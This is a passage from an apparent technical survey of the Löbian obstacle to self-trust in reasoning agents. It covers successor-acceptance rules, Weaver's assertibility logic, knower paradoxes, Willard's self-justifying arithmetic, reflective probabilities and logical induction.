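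*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* also reports a rule, credited to Wei, that avoids the circular definition. A program X takes the chocolate and accepts Y if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and that X would accept every successor Y accepts. X accepts its own copy, since the copy accepts the same successors as X. If PA is sound, X would have accepted every later program in the line, so each one takes the chocolate. The drawback is that X can't accept a successor with wider standards than its own, even when those standards are safe.

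Payor's design meets the weak reading for programs of this simple kind. An agent in PA+2 or in the endless row would rewrite its code if it applied its test for new programs to itself. Payor's program passes its own test, so it can keep its code and run a copy. It does not meet the strong reading, because it cannot conclude that its line will take the chocolate for ever. It also passes partly because Payor changed the test from checking for the outcome the designer wanted, as the first design did, to checking for a property that guarantees this outcome only if T is sound, or nearly so.

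Payor called the change problem-specific and brittle, and noted that someone had proposed the idea thirteen years earlier. He suspects that the difficulty with the first design comes from requiring a proof of some fixed length to show that later proofs of every length can be trusted, and that a better account of proof lengths would make his adjustment unnecessary. Still, his result shows that an agent's test can approve the program running it without any change to T.

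### Acting on a logic without believing it sound

If an agent can act well without proving that its logic is sound, Löb's theorem may never have been an obstacle. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that it was not, because every agent that acts on its reasoning must already assume that reasoning is sound, and no agent can justify that assumption from first principles. The post compares this to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that logic alone cannot show that the future will resemble the past.

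The argument depends on the difference between a logic's symbols and what they refer to. Soundness concerns both, because a logic is sound when what it proves is true of the agent's surroundings. A chess program whose rules omit castling can reason without error and still be wrong about the game. On this view, belief in soundness belongs outside the logic. The agent starts with this belief, tests it against experience, and changes the logic or its interpretation when predictions fail. An agent that believes a logic is sound will accept any proof in that logic, whoever produced it, so it can delegate to an assistant without difficulty.

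Abram Demski objected in the discussion beneath the post that he could not find a new agent in this proposal. If the agent reasons from the belief that its logic, L, is sound, then it is using a stronger system, L plus that belief. It can trust agents that use L alone, but not agents that hold the same extra belief, including itself. If the agent doesn't use the belief, the proofs in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper apply as before. Demski asked for a design that specifies what the agent does with the belief.

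The author replied that the agent reasons as before but no longer has to prove its logic sound before relying on it. A parent that builds an assistant to produce proofs in L doesn't need to care what else the assistant believes, so long as its proofs are valid. In the author's later, more formal version, both agents may reason in the stronger system but accept only proofs in L from each other.

Demski replied by distinguishing the logic an agent uses from the logic it would endorse if asked. People who can ride a bicycle use knowledge about balance that they often would not endorse if asked. An agent's reasoning is valuable to it as long as it acts on that reasoning, but another agent can use the reasoning only by assuming that it leads to truths. Demski thought the proposal described agents that use a stronger system and endorse only a weaker one, which restated the original obstacle.

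The author accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs in the 2013 paper, but denied that an agent must endorse everything another agent relies on before trusting that agent. The author argued that a notion of trust is a bad one if it prevents every agent from trusting itself. The author and their interlocutor did not settle the matter, and they turned out to have been using the terms for the two kinds of acceptance in nearly opposite ways.

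Distinguishing existing proofs from those no one has found yet resolves part of the disagreement. As Demski pointed out, an agent can accept a proof it already has without any assurance that the logic is sound, because it can check each line. The obstacle concerns the proofs not yet found. An agent can use the rule "accept any proof in L" to decide what to do when a proof arrives, but not to decide whether to build the program that will look for one.

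A designer can write a rule for that decision too, and Payor's program follows one. It accepts a successor whose rule guarantees that the right proofs will exist, without ever having to conclude that the proofs will be correct. This supports the author's claim that suitable conduct can replace belief in soundness. It also supports Demski, because only a specific test produces that conduct, and a slightly different test, like C, licenses everything.

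A rule can permit an agent to run its program without giving it a reason to prefer that to an alternative. Suppose the register agent knows that its program will find a proof tomorrow and act on it, scoring 20 if the action works and −1,000 if it doesn't. Someone offers the agent a guaranteed 15 to stay switched off. To prefer running its program, the agent needs a reason to expect the action to work. The rule doesn't provide one, so the designer would have to write in the preference as well.

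## Logics in which a system can vouch for its own reasoning

Some proposals loosen the criterion for action so that an agent can act without believing that its actions will work. Others try to let the agent hold that belief by changing its logic so that some step of Löb's proof fails.

### Assertible instead of true

Weaver adds a predicate for assertibility to the agent's theory. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification. In mathematics this means a proof, understood as an argument that establishes its conclusion rather than a string of symbols that a checker accepts. Let Wφ mean that φ is assertible. The predicate applies to every sentence of the language, including those that contain W, and it has six axioms.

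| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| W(A and B) ↔ (WA and WB) | A conjunction is assertible exactly when both parts are |
| W(A or B) ↔ (WA or WB) | A disjunction is assertible exactly when at least one part is |
| W(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, W A(n) | A general statement is assertible exactly when every case is |
| (for some n, W A(n)) → W(for some n, A(n)) | If some case is assertible, so is the statement that there is one |
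| W(A → B) → (WA → WB) | What follows assertibly from something assertible is assertible |
| A → WA | Capture: if A, then A is assertible |

Capture, A → WA, holds because we must be able to recognise a proof as a proof, so we can always turn a proof of A into a proof that A is provable. Weaver leaves out the converse, WA → A, which he calls release, because adopting it would mean accepting every proof as sound, including proofs that use release.

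He also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that "A or not A" holds for every A. If two proofs each depend on the other being valid, there may be no fact about whether either one is valid. He keeps the usual logic for sentences of ordinary arithmetic.

These restrictions keep self-reference from leading to contradictions. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. So L is false, which means that "L is not assertible" is false. In ordinary logic, L would then be assertible. Since capture also makes "not L" assertible, a contradiction would be assertible. Intuitionistic logic doesn't allow the step from "it is false that L is not assertible" to "L is assertible". Adding release would produce an actual contradiction, because WL → L and the falsity of L together imply that L is not assertible, which is L itself.

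### A system that affirms its own theorems

Let T be a theory that extends PA. The theory T<sub>W</sub> adds to T the symbol W, the axioms for W, induction for sentences that contain W, and the jump axiom. The jump axiom is the statement that all the other axioms of T<sub>W</sub> are assertible. Capture already gives this for each axiom separately, but the next argument needs a single statement that covers them all. Let □ mean provability in T<sub>W</sub>.

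T<sub>W</sub> can now reason about an arbitrary proof in T<sub>W</sub>:

1. Each axiom used in the proof is assertible, by the jump axiom. The jump axiom is itself assertible, by capture.
2. If two earlier lines A and A → B are assertible, then B is too, by the fifth axiom in the table. (When the lines begin with "for every n", the third axiom moves W past these words and back again.)
3. By induction on the lines, the last line is assertible.

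So T<sub>W</sub> proves, as one general statement, that □φ → Wφ for every φ. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. By the argument Weaver used against coherent theories, T<sub>W</sub> proves that for each number g it can prove that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and by the third axiom so is the statement that no number codes such a proof.

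Löb's proof stops at line 9, where it needs □φ → φ. With □φ → Wφ instead, the next line is only □L → Wφ, which does not yield L. For a similar reason, T<sub>W</sub> cannot in general derive Wφ from WWφ. It proves □(Wφ) → WWφ, so if it also proved WWφ → Wφ for every φ, it would prove □(Wφ) → Wφ and therefore, by Löb's theorem, Wφ for every φ.

Weaver proves that if T is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, T<sub>W</sub> does not prove A, or A with any finite number of Ws in front. His proof counts sentences as false in stages. At stage 0, the false sentences of arithmetic count as false, but nothing of the form WA does. At each later stage, WA counts as false if A did at the stage before. Capture never counts as false, because whenever WA counts as false, A already does. Release counts as false at stage 0, because 0 = 1 counts as false there and W(0 = 1) does not. None of the axioms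 of T<sub>W</sub> ever counts as false, and the rules of inference preserve this, so no theorem does either. If A is a false sentence of arithmetic, A with k Ws in front counts as false at stage k, so it is not a theorem.

The condition that T is sound matters because, if T is merely consistent, T<sub>W</sub> is consistent too but may prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. For example, let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Then T<sub>W</sub> proves □(0 = 1), and therefore W(0 = 1).

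Weaver's earlier systems included a release rule, which lets one infer A after proving WA. He dropped it because it weakens the system's endorsement of its own proofs. If a proof uses the rule k times, the system can show only that the conclusion is assertible with k + 1 Ws in front.

### What an assertible licence is worth

Weaver pairs the new logic with a new rule that whenever A licenses an action, WA licenses it too. Together they resolve all of his cases of blocked action. For instance, T<sub>W</sub> can infer "A or WA" from "A or □A", and then infer WA. If T<sub>W</sub> has proved that every A(n) is provable, it can infer that the general statement is assertible, which licenses the same actions as the general statement itself.

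An observer who knows that T is sound can see that the rule is safe for sentences of arithmetic, because T<sub>W</sub> proves WA only when A is true. The agent also gains a belief about its own program. Suppose the register agent reasons in T<sub>W</sub>. If it performs b, then □(b → G), so b → G is assertible. By capture, "the agent performs b" is also assertible, and therefore so is G. The agent can prove this for every action on its list, without knowing which one it will take.

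How useful the belief is depends on what the agent can prove about W. All six axioms and the jump axiom remain true if W applies to every sentence, so a consistent T<sub>W</sub> cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. Nor could one add that statement as an axiom, because together with □(0 = 1) → W(0 = 1) it would let the system prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem forbids. Whatever predicate replaces W, a consistent system of this strength may prove that the predicate applies to all the system's theorems, or that it does not apply to 0 = 1, but not both.

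"Assertible" licenses an action only because the designer wrote a rule to that effect. If someone offers the agent a guaranteed 15 to stay switched off, the agent can prove that its program's success is assertible, but not that assertible things happen, so it still has no reason to refuse.

### Building a successor with assertibility

Weaver's simplest suggestion for an agent that wants to build a successor is to let the successor think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

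For successors that do act, he adds an infinite list of number constants, κ<sub>1</sub>, κ<sub>2</sub>, κ<sub>3</sub>, ..., with an axiom that each is one more than the next. Agent 1 may perform b once it has proved that, if it performs b, G holds with κ<sub>1</sub> Ws in front. Agent 2 needs a proof with κ<sub>2</sub> Ws, and so on. All the agents reason in the same system.

Suppose agent 1 can prove that agent 2, once switched on, will take some action. Agent 2 will take it only if it has proved that G then holds, with κ<sub>2</sub> Ws in front of the statement. Whatever is provable is assertible, so agent 1 can infer the same statement with κ<sub>2</sub> + 1 Ws in front. That equals κ<sub>1</sub>, the number agent 1 needs, so it may build agent 2. When agent 1 instead judges the action it is taking now, the same reasoning gives κ<sub>1</sub> + 1 Ws, and it has no general way to remove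 the extra one. Parametric polymorphism also left the agent one step short.

Weaver suggests thinking of κ<sub>1</sub> as some unspecified very large number, but the axioms imply that κ<sub>1</sub> is at least 1, at least 2, and so on, so it cannot be an ordinary number. His consistency result concerns finite numbers of Ws, and he assumes without proof that versions of both theorems hold for the larger system.

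The procrastination paradox shows that every agent can have such a licence even though the goal is never achieved. Let G be "some agent presses the button", and let each agent wait if it has a licence to wait. If agent 1 waits, then agent 2 either presses the button or waits. If agent 2 presses, G is true, and capture puts κ<sub>1</sub> Ws in front. If agent 2 waits, it has a proof that G holds with κ<sub>2</sub> Ws in front, so G holds with κ<sub>1</sub> Ws in front. Either way, agent 1 has its licence to wait. The same argument applies to every later agent, so no one presses the button. Weaver called his construction nonstandard and doubted that the problem, as posed, has a standard solution.

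### Why the usual logics of knowledge break down

Philosophers and computer scientists use logics to describe agents, where Kφ means the agent knows φ and Bφ means it believes φ. Nearly all of these logics include distribution and necessitation, with K or B in place of □. The three standard logics add the following axioms.

| Logic | Subject | Further axioms |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | Knowledge | Kφ → φ; Kφ → KKφ |
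| S5 | Knowledge | Kφ → φ; if not Kφ, then K(not Kφ) |
| KD45 | Belief | Not both Bφ and B(not φ); Bφ → BBφ; if not Bφ, then B(not Bφ) |

The axiom Kφ → KKφ, called positive introspection, has the same form as internal necessitation, and S5 implies it. So once the language contains self-referential sentences, Löb's proof works in S4, S5 and KD45. The proof assumes Kφ → φ, which is an axiom of S4 and S5 for every φ, so both logics prove everything. KD45 has no axiom that beliefs are true, but it rules out believing 0 = 1. "The agent does not believe that 0 = 1" is equivalent to "if the agent believes that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem KD45 also proves 0 = 1.

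*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* objects to banning self-referential sentences because people understand them perfectly well. Game theorists even use one to define common knowledge, roughly as "φ is true, and everybody knows this sentence".

The paper's two replacement logics drop positive introspection, so Löb's proof fails at line 7. They also drop the axioms about knowing what one does not know or believe, since these would bring positive introspection back. They keep distribution, necessitation and the axiom that knowledge is true. In the first logic, an agent may believe φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second requires only that the agent not *know* that it fails to know φ.

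This is not enough for knowledge. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (Gorbow, 2023) restates a theorem that Richard Montague proved in 1963, which does not require introspection. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D".

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D.
2. Hence the agent does not know D.
3. This is what D says, so D is proved.
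4. By necessitation, the agent knows D, which contradicts line 2.

Montague's argument uses only the truth axiom and necessitation, and both replacement logics have these for knowledge. Their treatment of knowledge therefore becomes inconsistent once one adds the self-referential sentences they were designed to handle. The paper proves its logics sound, but without adding any such sentence. The argument does not apply to belief, because belief has no truth axiom.

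Giving up positive introspection would have serious drawbacks even if it worked. Suppose an agent knows that it knows exactly the sentences its program outputs. If it knows φ, its program outputs φ after finitely many steps. An agent that can do arithmetic can check those steps, so it knows that its program outputs φ, and hence that it knows φ. An agent without positive introspection must therefore lack basic arithmetic, the ability to draw simple conclusions, or knowledge of its own program, and lacking the last would defeat the purpose of reflective trust.

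### Knowing one's code but not one's truthfulness

The opposite choice is to keep positive introspection and knowledge of the code, as Alexander (2013) does in *A machine that knows its own code*. For each program number n, he lists axioms that include arithmetic, distribution, positive introspection, and the statement that the machine knows exactly what program n outputs. The machine also knows each of these axioms. By Kleene's theorem, some program n outputs exactly the consequences of its own list, and Alexander takes that program as the machine. All the axioms on its list are then true, so everything the machine knows is true.

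The list does not include Kφ → φ. This is true of the machine for every φ, but the machine does not know it, so it cannot use it as a premise to carry out Löb's proof or Montague's. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) likewise restores consistency by weakening the assumption that a knower knows its own truthfulness, while still assuming that the knower is truthful.

Timothy Carlson showed in 2000 that a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* program, provided it does not know which one. A truthful machine can instead know its exact code, but an earlier theorem of William Reinhardt's shows that it cannot then also know that it is truthful. This is the simplest form of the obstacle to reflective trust, which requires both kinds of knowledge.

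Alexander reports that when a group of machines know one another's code, each can also know that the machines below it in some ordering are truthful, as long as the ordering contains no endless descent. If the ordering does contain one, no such machines can exist that also know some basic facts about ordinals. This agrees with the earlier result that an endless sequence of theories, each proving the next one sound, is false of the ordinary natural numbers.

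A machine might still come to trust itself on empirical grounds. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) recalls Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective knowledge. A mathematician might accept on empirical grounds that her mathematics is sound, yet deny that mathematics can prove it. But she must keep the two kinds of knowledge separate, because adding the claim of soundness to the premises of her proofs would only repeat the step from T to T+1.

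Gorbow adds a truth predicate to say more within a single system. His system proves the general statement that whatever an agent knows is true, and it remains consistent with necessitation. But its truth predicate is limited. If the system proves that φ is true, it also proves φ, but it does not prove the conditional "if φ is true, then φ" for every φ. Nor does it prove that everything provable in the system is known. Weaver's system, by contrast, has a predicate that covers all its theorems, but it cannot prove that this predicate excludes 0 = 1.

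### Arithmetic weak enough to prove itself consistent

Löb's theorem also assumes a certain amount of arithmetic. Since 1993, Dan Willard has studied theories that have less of it and can prove their own consistency. *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (Willard, 2013) describes systems with an axiom to the effect that no contradiction follows from the other axioms together with the axiom itself. Adding such an axiom to PA produces an inconsistent theory, but Willard's systems stay consistent because of two restrictions.

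These theories prove that every two numbers have a sum, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. They can still express "z is the product of x and y" using division, so they can prove, for example, that 6 × 2 = 12. Some of them prove every Π<sub>1</sub> theorem of PA.

The second restriction is on what counts as a proof. Willard uses semantic tableaux, in which one assumes that a sentence is false and follows the consequences until every branch ends in a contradiction. A tableau proof cannot quote an earlier result, so given proofs of A and of A → B, one must construct a new proof of B, which may be vastly longer. This removes the easy justification for distribution, the principle that lines 4 and 5 of Löb's proof depend on. A stronger version of the method lets a proof reuse earlier results that are Π<sub>1</sub> sentences or their negations.

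Willard argues that multiplication matters because of how fast it makes numbers grow. Doubling 2 a hundred times gives a number with 102 binary digits, while squaring it a hundred times gives one with about 10<sup>30</sup>. Since numbers code proofs, a theory in which every number has a square can show in a few lines that some numbers are large enough to code immensely long proofs, and Gödel's argument then applies again. Most systems that prove that any two numbers have a product cannot prove their own consistency, even for tableau proofs. If the rules allow slightly more complex results to be reused, addition alone brings the problem back.

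The loss is smaller in practice than it sounds. Willard's systems can prove that multiplication with rounding, as computers do it, always gives a result. They can also treat the left and right halves of a product's digits as two separate numbers.

In return, an agent gains some trust in its own proofs. Once it has proved a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, it knows that it need not search for a proof of the negation. One of Willard's systems also proves □φ → φ whenever a finite calculation can settle φ, or φ is the claim that some number passes such a calculation. If the register agent uses this system to look for proofs that a pair of numbers has the right sum and product, it can prove that every pair its checker accepts is correct and that the checker will never accept 5 + 1 = 8, so it meets the strong reading for sentences of these two kinds.

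The range does not extend to all Π<sub>1</sub> sentences, such as "the file is intact at every step". Consistency was enough for such goals in Fallenstein's sound row of theories, but that argument relied on a calculation that would reveal any damage. Willard's systems cannot prove in general that a number coding this calculation exists. An agent using one of these systems can trust a proof that the lamp will light at some time but not, in general, a proof that the file will stay intact, whereas the reverse holds in Fallenstein's row.

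A system's proof of its own consistency is also a weak reason to trust the system. The consistency statement is an axiom, so the proof is one line long, and an inconsistent system with the same axiom could prove it just as easily. The reason to believe the statement comes from outside the system: Willard's theorem that his systems are consistent if the axioms they start from are true. Even a consistent system can have axioms that don't fit the world. The register agent with the false hardware axiom could correctly affirm that its system is consistent and still write 5 and 1.

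## Self-trust in probabilistic beliefs

Every agent discussed so far either accepts a sentence or does not. An agent with degrees of belief could trust itself as people usually do, by expecting most of its confident beliefs to be true. The soundness schema is stricter because it allows no mistakes, so Löb's theorem might not rule out this weaker kind of self-trust.

### Deferring to one's later beliefs

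In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this kind of trust, the reflection principle. Let P<sub>0</sub> be an agent's probabilities now and P<sub>1</sub> its probabilities at some later time. For every sentence A and every number x,

> P<sub>0</sub>(A | P<sub>1</sub>(A) = x) = x,

where the bar means "given that". So given that the agent will later believe A to degree x, it now believes A to degree x.

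Suppose an agent wonders whether a machine is faulty and will see a test result tomorrow. It assigns probability 2/3 to ending up 90 per cent sure of a fault, and 1/3 to ending up 30 per cent sure. By the principle, its probability of a fault today must be 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. If it assigned 0.5 today, it would expect its own probability to rise, and would have no reason to wait before raising it.

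Fuchs and Schack (2011), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, derive the reflection principle from the requirement that an agent avoid combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. An investor who buys 500 shares at $20, changes his mind about the company, and sells them the next day at $18 loses $1,000 without being irrational. But if he was certain when he bought them that he would come to regard $18 as the fair price, it was foolish to pay $20.

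The full argument covers agents that are unsure what they will believe. Say an agent sees a 50 per cent chance that its probability for A will be 0.6 tomorrow, and that its probability for A now, given that this happens, is 0.8. A bookmaker can offer it three deals, each fair by the agent's own probabilities at the time:

1. Today, the agent pays 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A is true, with a refund if tomorrow's probability is not 0.6.
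2. Today, it pays 5 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if tomorrow's probability is 0.6.
3. Tomorrow, if its probability is 0.6, it sells the first ticket for 60 cents.

The agent loses money either way. If tomorrow's probability is 0.6, it loses 20 cents on the first ticket and gains 5 on the second. Otherwise it gets its refund and loses the 5 cents it paid for the second ticket.

The principle looks wrong when an agent expects its judgment to get worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of Ulysses, who knew the Sirens would entrance him. Suppose he is certain that when he hears them, he will be 99 per cent sure it is safe to steer towards them. Under the principle, he should already be 99 per cent sure. The betting argument shows only that someone could profit from Ulysses if he were free to bet while entranced. He can prevent this by having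 his crew tie him to the mast, without adopting his later opinion now.

For an agent judging the program it is running now, the version that matters most has the same time on both sides: P<sub>0</sub>(A | P<sub>0</sub>(A) = x) = x. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this follows from the laws of probability if the agent knows exactly what its own probabilities are. (Whether a doctor who has just realised that she hasn't slept for 36 hours ought to obey it is a further question.)

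An agent that can do arithmetic cannot always have such exact knowledge. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence V equivalent to "this agent gives V a probability below 0.3". If the agent knew exactly what probability it gives V, it would know whether V is true, so it would have to give V probability 1 if V is true and 0 if V is false. But V is false if the agent gives it probability 1, and true if the agent gives it probability 0.

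### Löb's theorem with probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong examined what happens to Löb's proof when "φ is provable" becomes "φ has a high probability". The three rules about □ have natural counterparts:

- If the system proves A, it proves that its probability for A exceeds any given number below 1.
- If A → B has a probability of at least 1 − a, and A has one of at least 1 − b, then B has one of at least 1 − a − b.
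- If A has a probability of at least 1 − a, the system is as near to certain as one likes that A has a probability of at least 1 − a − b, where b can be any positive number, however small.

The third rule replaces internal necessitation, and it includes the extra b because the system's information about its own probabilities is only approximate. The extra b is enough to block the proof. Let L now be equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ". Löb's argument requires a proof of this conditional, but with b set at 0.01, it yields only "if L has a probability of at least 0.91, then φ". Some gap between the two thresholds remains however small b is.

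A theorem can be true even if one proof of it fails, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. The system refutes 5 + 1 = 8, so it can prove that its probability for 5 + 1 = 8 is below 0.1. It can therefore prove "if 5 + 1 = 8 has a probability of at least 0.9, then 5 + 1 = 8", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for high probability, the system would have to prove 5 + 1 = 8.

This shows that a restriction on provability does not apply to high probability, but not that an agent's confident beliefs are true. The system can prove the conditional about 5 + 1 = 8 only because it already rejects 5 + 1 = 8. A designer should not want such a conditional for every sentence, since an agent that is rightly 90 per cent sure of each of a hundred things should expect to be wrong about ten. Löb's theorem still applies to what the system proves in the ordinary sense. Armstrong assumed probabilities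 that obey these rules without constructing any, and an agent could use them only if a program could compute them.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

In the 2013 paper *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that suitable probabilities exist. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences.

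The paper starts from a theory T and adds a symbol P to its language. It then looks for a function P, outside the language, that gives a probability to every sentence, including those that contain the symbol. The function must be coherent, which here means that P(φ) is the weighted share of models in which φ is true, for some fixed way of weighting the models. It must also be certain of everything T proves. In the paper's reflection principle, P(φ) is the function's actual value and P('φ') is the expression for that value inside the language. For every sentence φ of the enlarged language and all rational numbers a and b,

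> if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

For example, if P(φ) = 0.7, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('φ') lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and to the statement that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but need not assign probability 1 to the statement that it is exactly 0.7. It also follows that if P assigns positive probability to "a ≤ P('φ') ≤ b", then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

The principle would be contradictory if it held in both directions for open intervals. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows this with a sentence N equivalent to "P('N') < 1". If P(N) is below 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P('N') < 1", which is equivalent to N, so P(N) is 1. A two-way principle would also imply that if P(N) is 1, it is below 1. Under the one-way principle, P(N) is 1, and P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that P('N') is exactly 1.

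The sentence V is equivalent to "P('V') < 0.3", so P(V) can only be 0.3. If P(V) were higher, P would assign probability 1 to "P('V') > 0.3", which implies that V is false, so P(V) would be 0. If P(V) were lower, P would assign probability 1 to "P('V') < 0.3", which is equivalent to V, so P(V) would be 1. At exactly 0.3, P assigns probability 1 to P('V') being within any given distance of 0.3. It assigns probability 0.3 to P('V') being slightly below 0.3 and 0.7 to its not being below.

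The proof that such a function exists starts with any coherent function P′ that assigns probability 1 to T's theorems. Every true statement of the form "a < P′(φ) < b" is rewritten with the symbol P in place of P′. The coherent functions that assign probability 1 to T's theorems and to all the rewritten statements form a set, and each member of this set describes P′ correctly. The set is never empty, because the symbol P can be interpreted as P′. The proof needs a function that belongs to its own set. Each set contains all mixtures of its members, and if a sequence of functions P′ and a sequence of members of their sets both converge, the limit of the members belongs to the set for the limit of the P′. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani's therefore guarantees that such a function exists.

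A graph can show this for V alone, with P′(V) as the input and the probabilities that functions in the set give V as the output. Every function gives V a probability of 1 if P′(V) is below 0.3 and 0 if it is above 0.3. If P′(V) is exactly 0.3, the list only confines the value to intervals around 0.3, so the functions may give V any probability from 0 to 1. The graph is therefore flat at 1, drops vertically to 0 at 0.3, and stays at 0 from there. The diagonal, where the output equals the input, crosses the drop at a height of 0.3.

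The proof doesn't give a way to calculate P, and if T contains PA, no program can calculate it. With such a program, we could extend T by going through all sentences in order. For each sentence, we would add either it or its negation, whichever the program first shows to have positive probability together with those already added. The result would be a consistent theory that settles every question of arithmetic, and no program can produce one.

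P also describes itself correctly only by giving weight to nonstandard models, which contain more than the ordinary whole numbers. In a model with only the ordinary whole numbers, a probability within 1/n of 0.3 for every n is exactly 0.3, which makes V false. So the 30 per cent probability of V must come from nonstandard models, in which P('V') falls short of 0.3 by less than any ordinary fraction. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every P that meets the principle gives all of its weight to nonstandard models. The endless sequences of sound-looking theories have the same drawback.

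On the strong reading, this is real progress for individual sentences. If an agent with these probabilities is certain that its probability for φ lies between 0.98 and 1, it gives φ a probability in that range, endpoints included. A proof-based agent, by contrast, may know that it could prove φ and still be unable to assert φ. But P cannot endorse the principle as a general truth about itself. Suppose P were certain of the general principle and of its own coherence, and let N be a sentence that is true exactly when P('N') is below 1. P would be certain that if P('N') were below 1, then P would be certain of N, so P('N') would be 1. P would therefore be certain that P('N') is 1 and that N is false, so P(N) would be 0. But then, by the principle, P would also be certain that P('N') is below 0.5, which is a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to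 its own coherence* strengthens this result by showing that P cannot give any positive probability to its own coherence together with the general principle.

The weak reading also needs a rule for how the agent acts on its probabilities. An obvious rule is to choose the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it, but this can fail. Suppose one box pays $10 if V is false and nothing if V is true, and another always pays $5. At P(V) = 0.3, the first box has an expected value of $7. An agent that is certain it will take the second box gives zero probability to taking the first. The principle does not constrain what it believes about V given that it takes the first box, so it may expect that box to be empty in that case. If it does, it takes the $5 and confirms its belief about what it would do, much like the self-driving car on the slow route.

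### Today's prices and tomorrow's

Christiano and his co-authors obtained coherent probabilities that no program can compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) constructs probabilities that are computable but become coherent only in the limit.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them every day, while a slow process outputs theorems of some theory Γ one at a time. It can therefore be uncertain about mathematics. For instance, before anyone has computed the 87,653rd digit of π, it can assign about 10 per cent probability to the digit being a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because if the digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms and must be as certain as they are.

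Garrabrant and colleagues define good revision by analogy with a stock market. The probability of φ on day n, written P<sub>n</sub>(φ), is the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true. A trader is a program that places orders each day based on the prices so far, and its orders must vary continuously with those prices. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader whose running time is polynomial in n can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The algorithm combines all these traders into one and searches each day for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, which a fixed-point theorem again guarantees exist.

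The self-trust theorem compares the price on day n with the price on a later day, f(n). Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … be sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time, let p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub>, … be thresholds between 0 and 1, which may depend on the prices so far, and let δ<sub>1</sub>, δ<sub>2</sub>, … be positive margins, also efficiently computable. Define a weight w<sub>n</sub> that is 0 if P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) is no higher than p<sub>n</sub>, is 1 if it is above p<sub>n</sub> + δ<sub>n</sub>, and rises in a straight line in between. Let E<sub>n</sub> be the inductor's expected value on day n, and let 1(φ<sub>n</sub>) be 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if not. Then

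> E<sub>n</sub>(1(φ<sub>n</sub>) × w<sub>n</sub>) ≳<sub>n</sub> p<sub>n</sub> × E<sub>n</sub>(w<sub>n</sub>),

where ≳<sub>n</sub> means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and, on day n, the inductor gives φ a probability of only 0.2. Suppose it also gives a probability of about 0.1 to its price for φ having risen clearly above 0.95 by day f(n), so E<sub>n</sub>(w<sub>n</sub>) is 0.1. By the theorem, its expectation that this happens *and* φ is true is at least about 0.095. Dividing by 0.1 shows that, conditional on its price rising that far, the inductor already gives φ a probability of at least about 0.95, even though its unconditional probability is only 0.2.

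The reason resembles the bookmaker's argument for van Fraassen's principle. If the inductor kept pricing φ at 80 cents in cases where its later price will exceed 95, a trader could buy φ in those cases, sell it later, and repeat this without end. The inductor only has to withstand bookmakers that are efficient programs, which is why a computable inductor can do so. Unlike Ulysses, who expects the Sirens to distort his judgment, a logical inductor has no reason to distrust its later prices unless someone tampers with it, because they come from more theorems and more computation under the same criterion.

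The sliding weight lets the theorem cover sentences about the inductor's own later prices. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "on day f(n), the price of this sentence will be below 50 cents". Given a later price of exactly 50 cents, φ<sub>n</sub> is false, and the inductor gives it a probability near 0. Given only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor gives it a probability of roughly 0.5. A theorem with a sharp cutoff would be false for φ<sub>n</sub>.

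Garrabrant and colleagues also consider sentences about their own price on the current day, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 80 cents". They show that, as the days pass, the price approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. A bookmaker who knew the exact price could still win every time by buying when it is below 80 cents and selling when it is not. Traders in the market cannot do this because their orders must change continuously with the price, so they cannot jump from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents. In *Self-referential probability*, Campbell-Moore (2016) suggests that an agent in such a case should not bet with its degrees of belief at all.

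A logical inductor comes to trust PA from PA's record, much as Yudkowsky described people doing. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to PA having no proof of a contradiction with g(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. So a register agent with these beliefs could become nearly certain that its checker will not accept a proof that 5 + 1 = 8 within any running time it can name. But its probability for "PA is consistent", which puts no limit on proof length, approaches neither 1 nor 0, because PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence.

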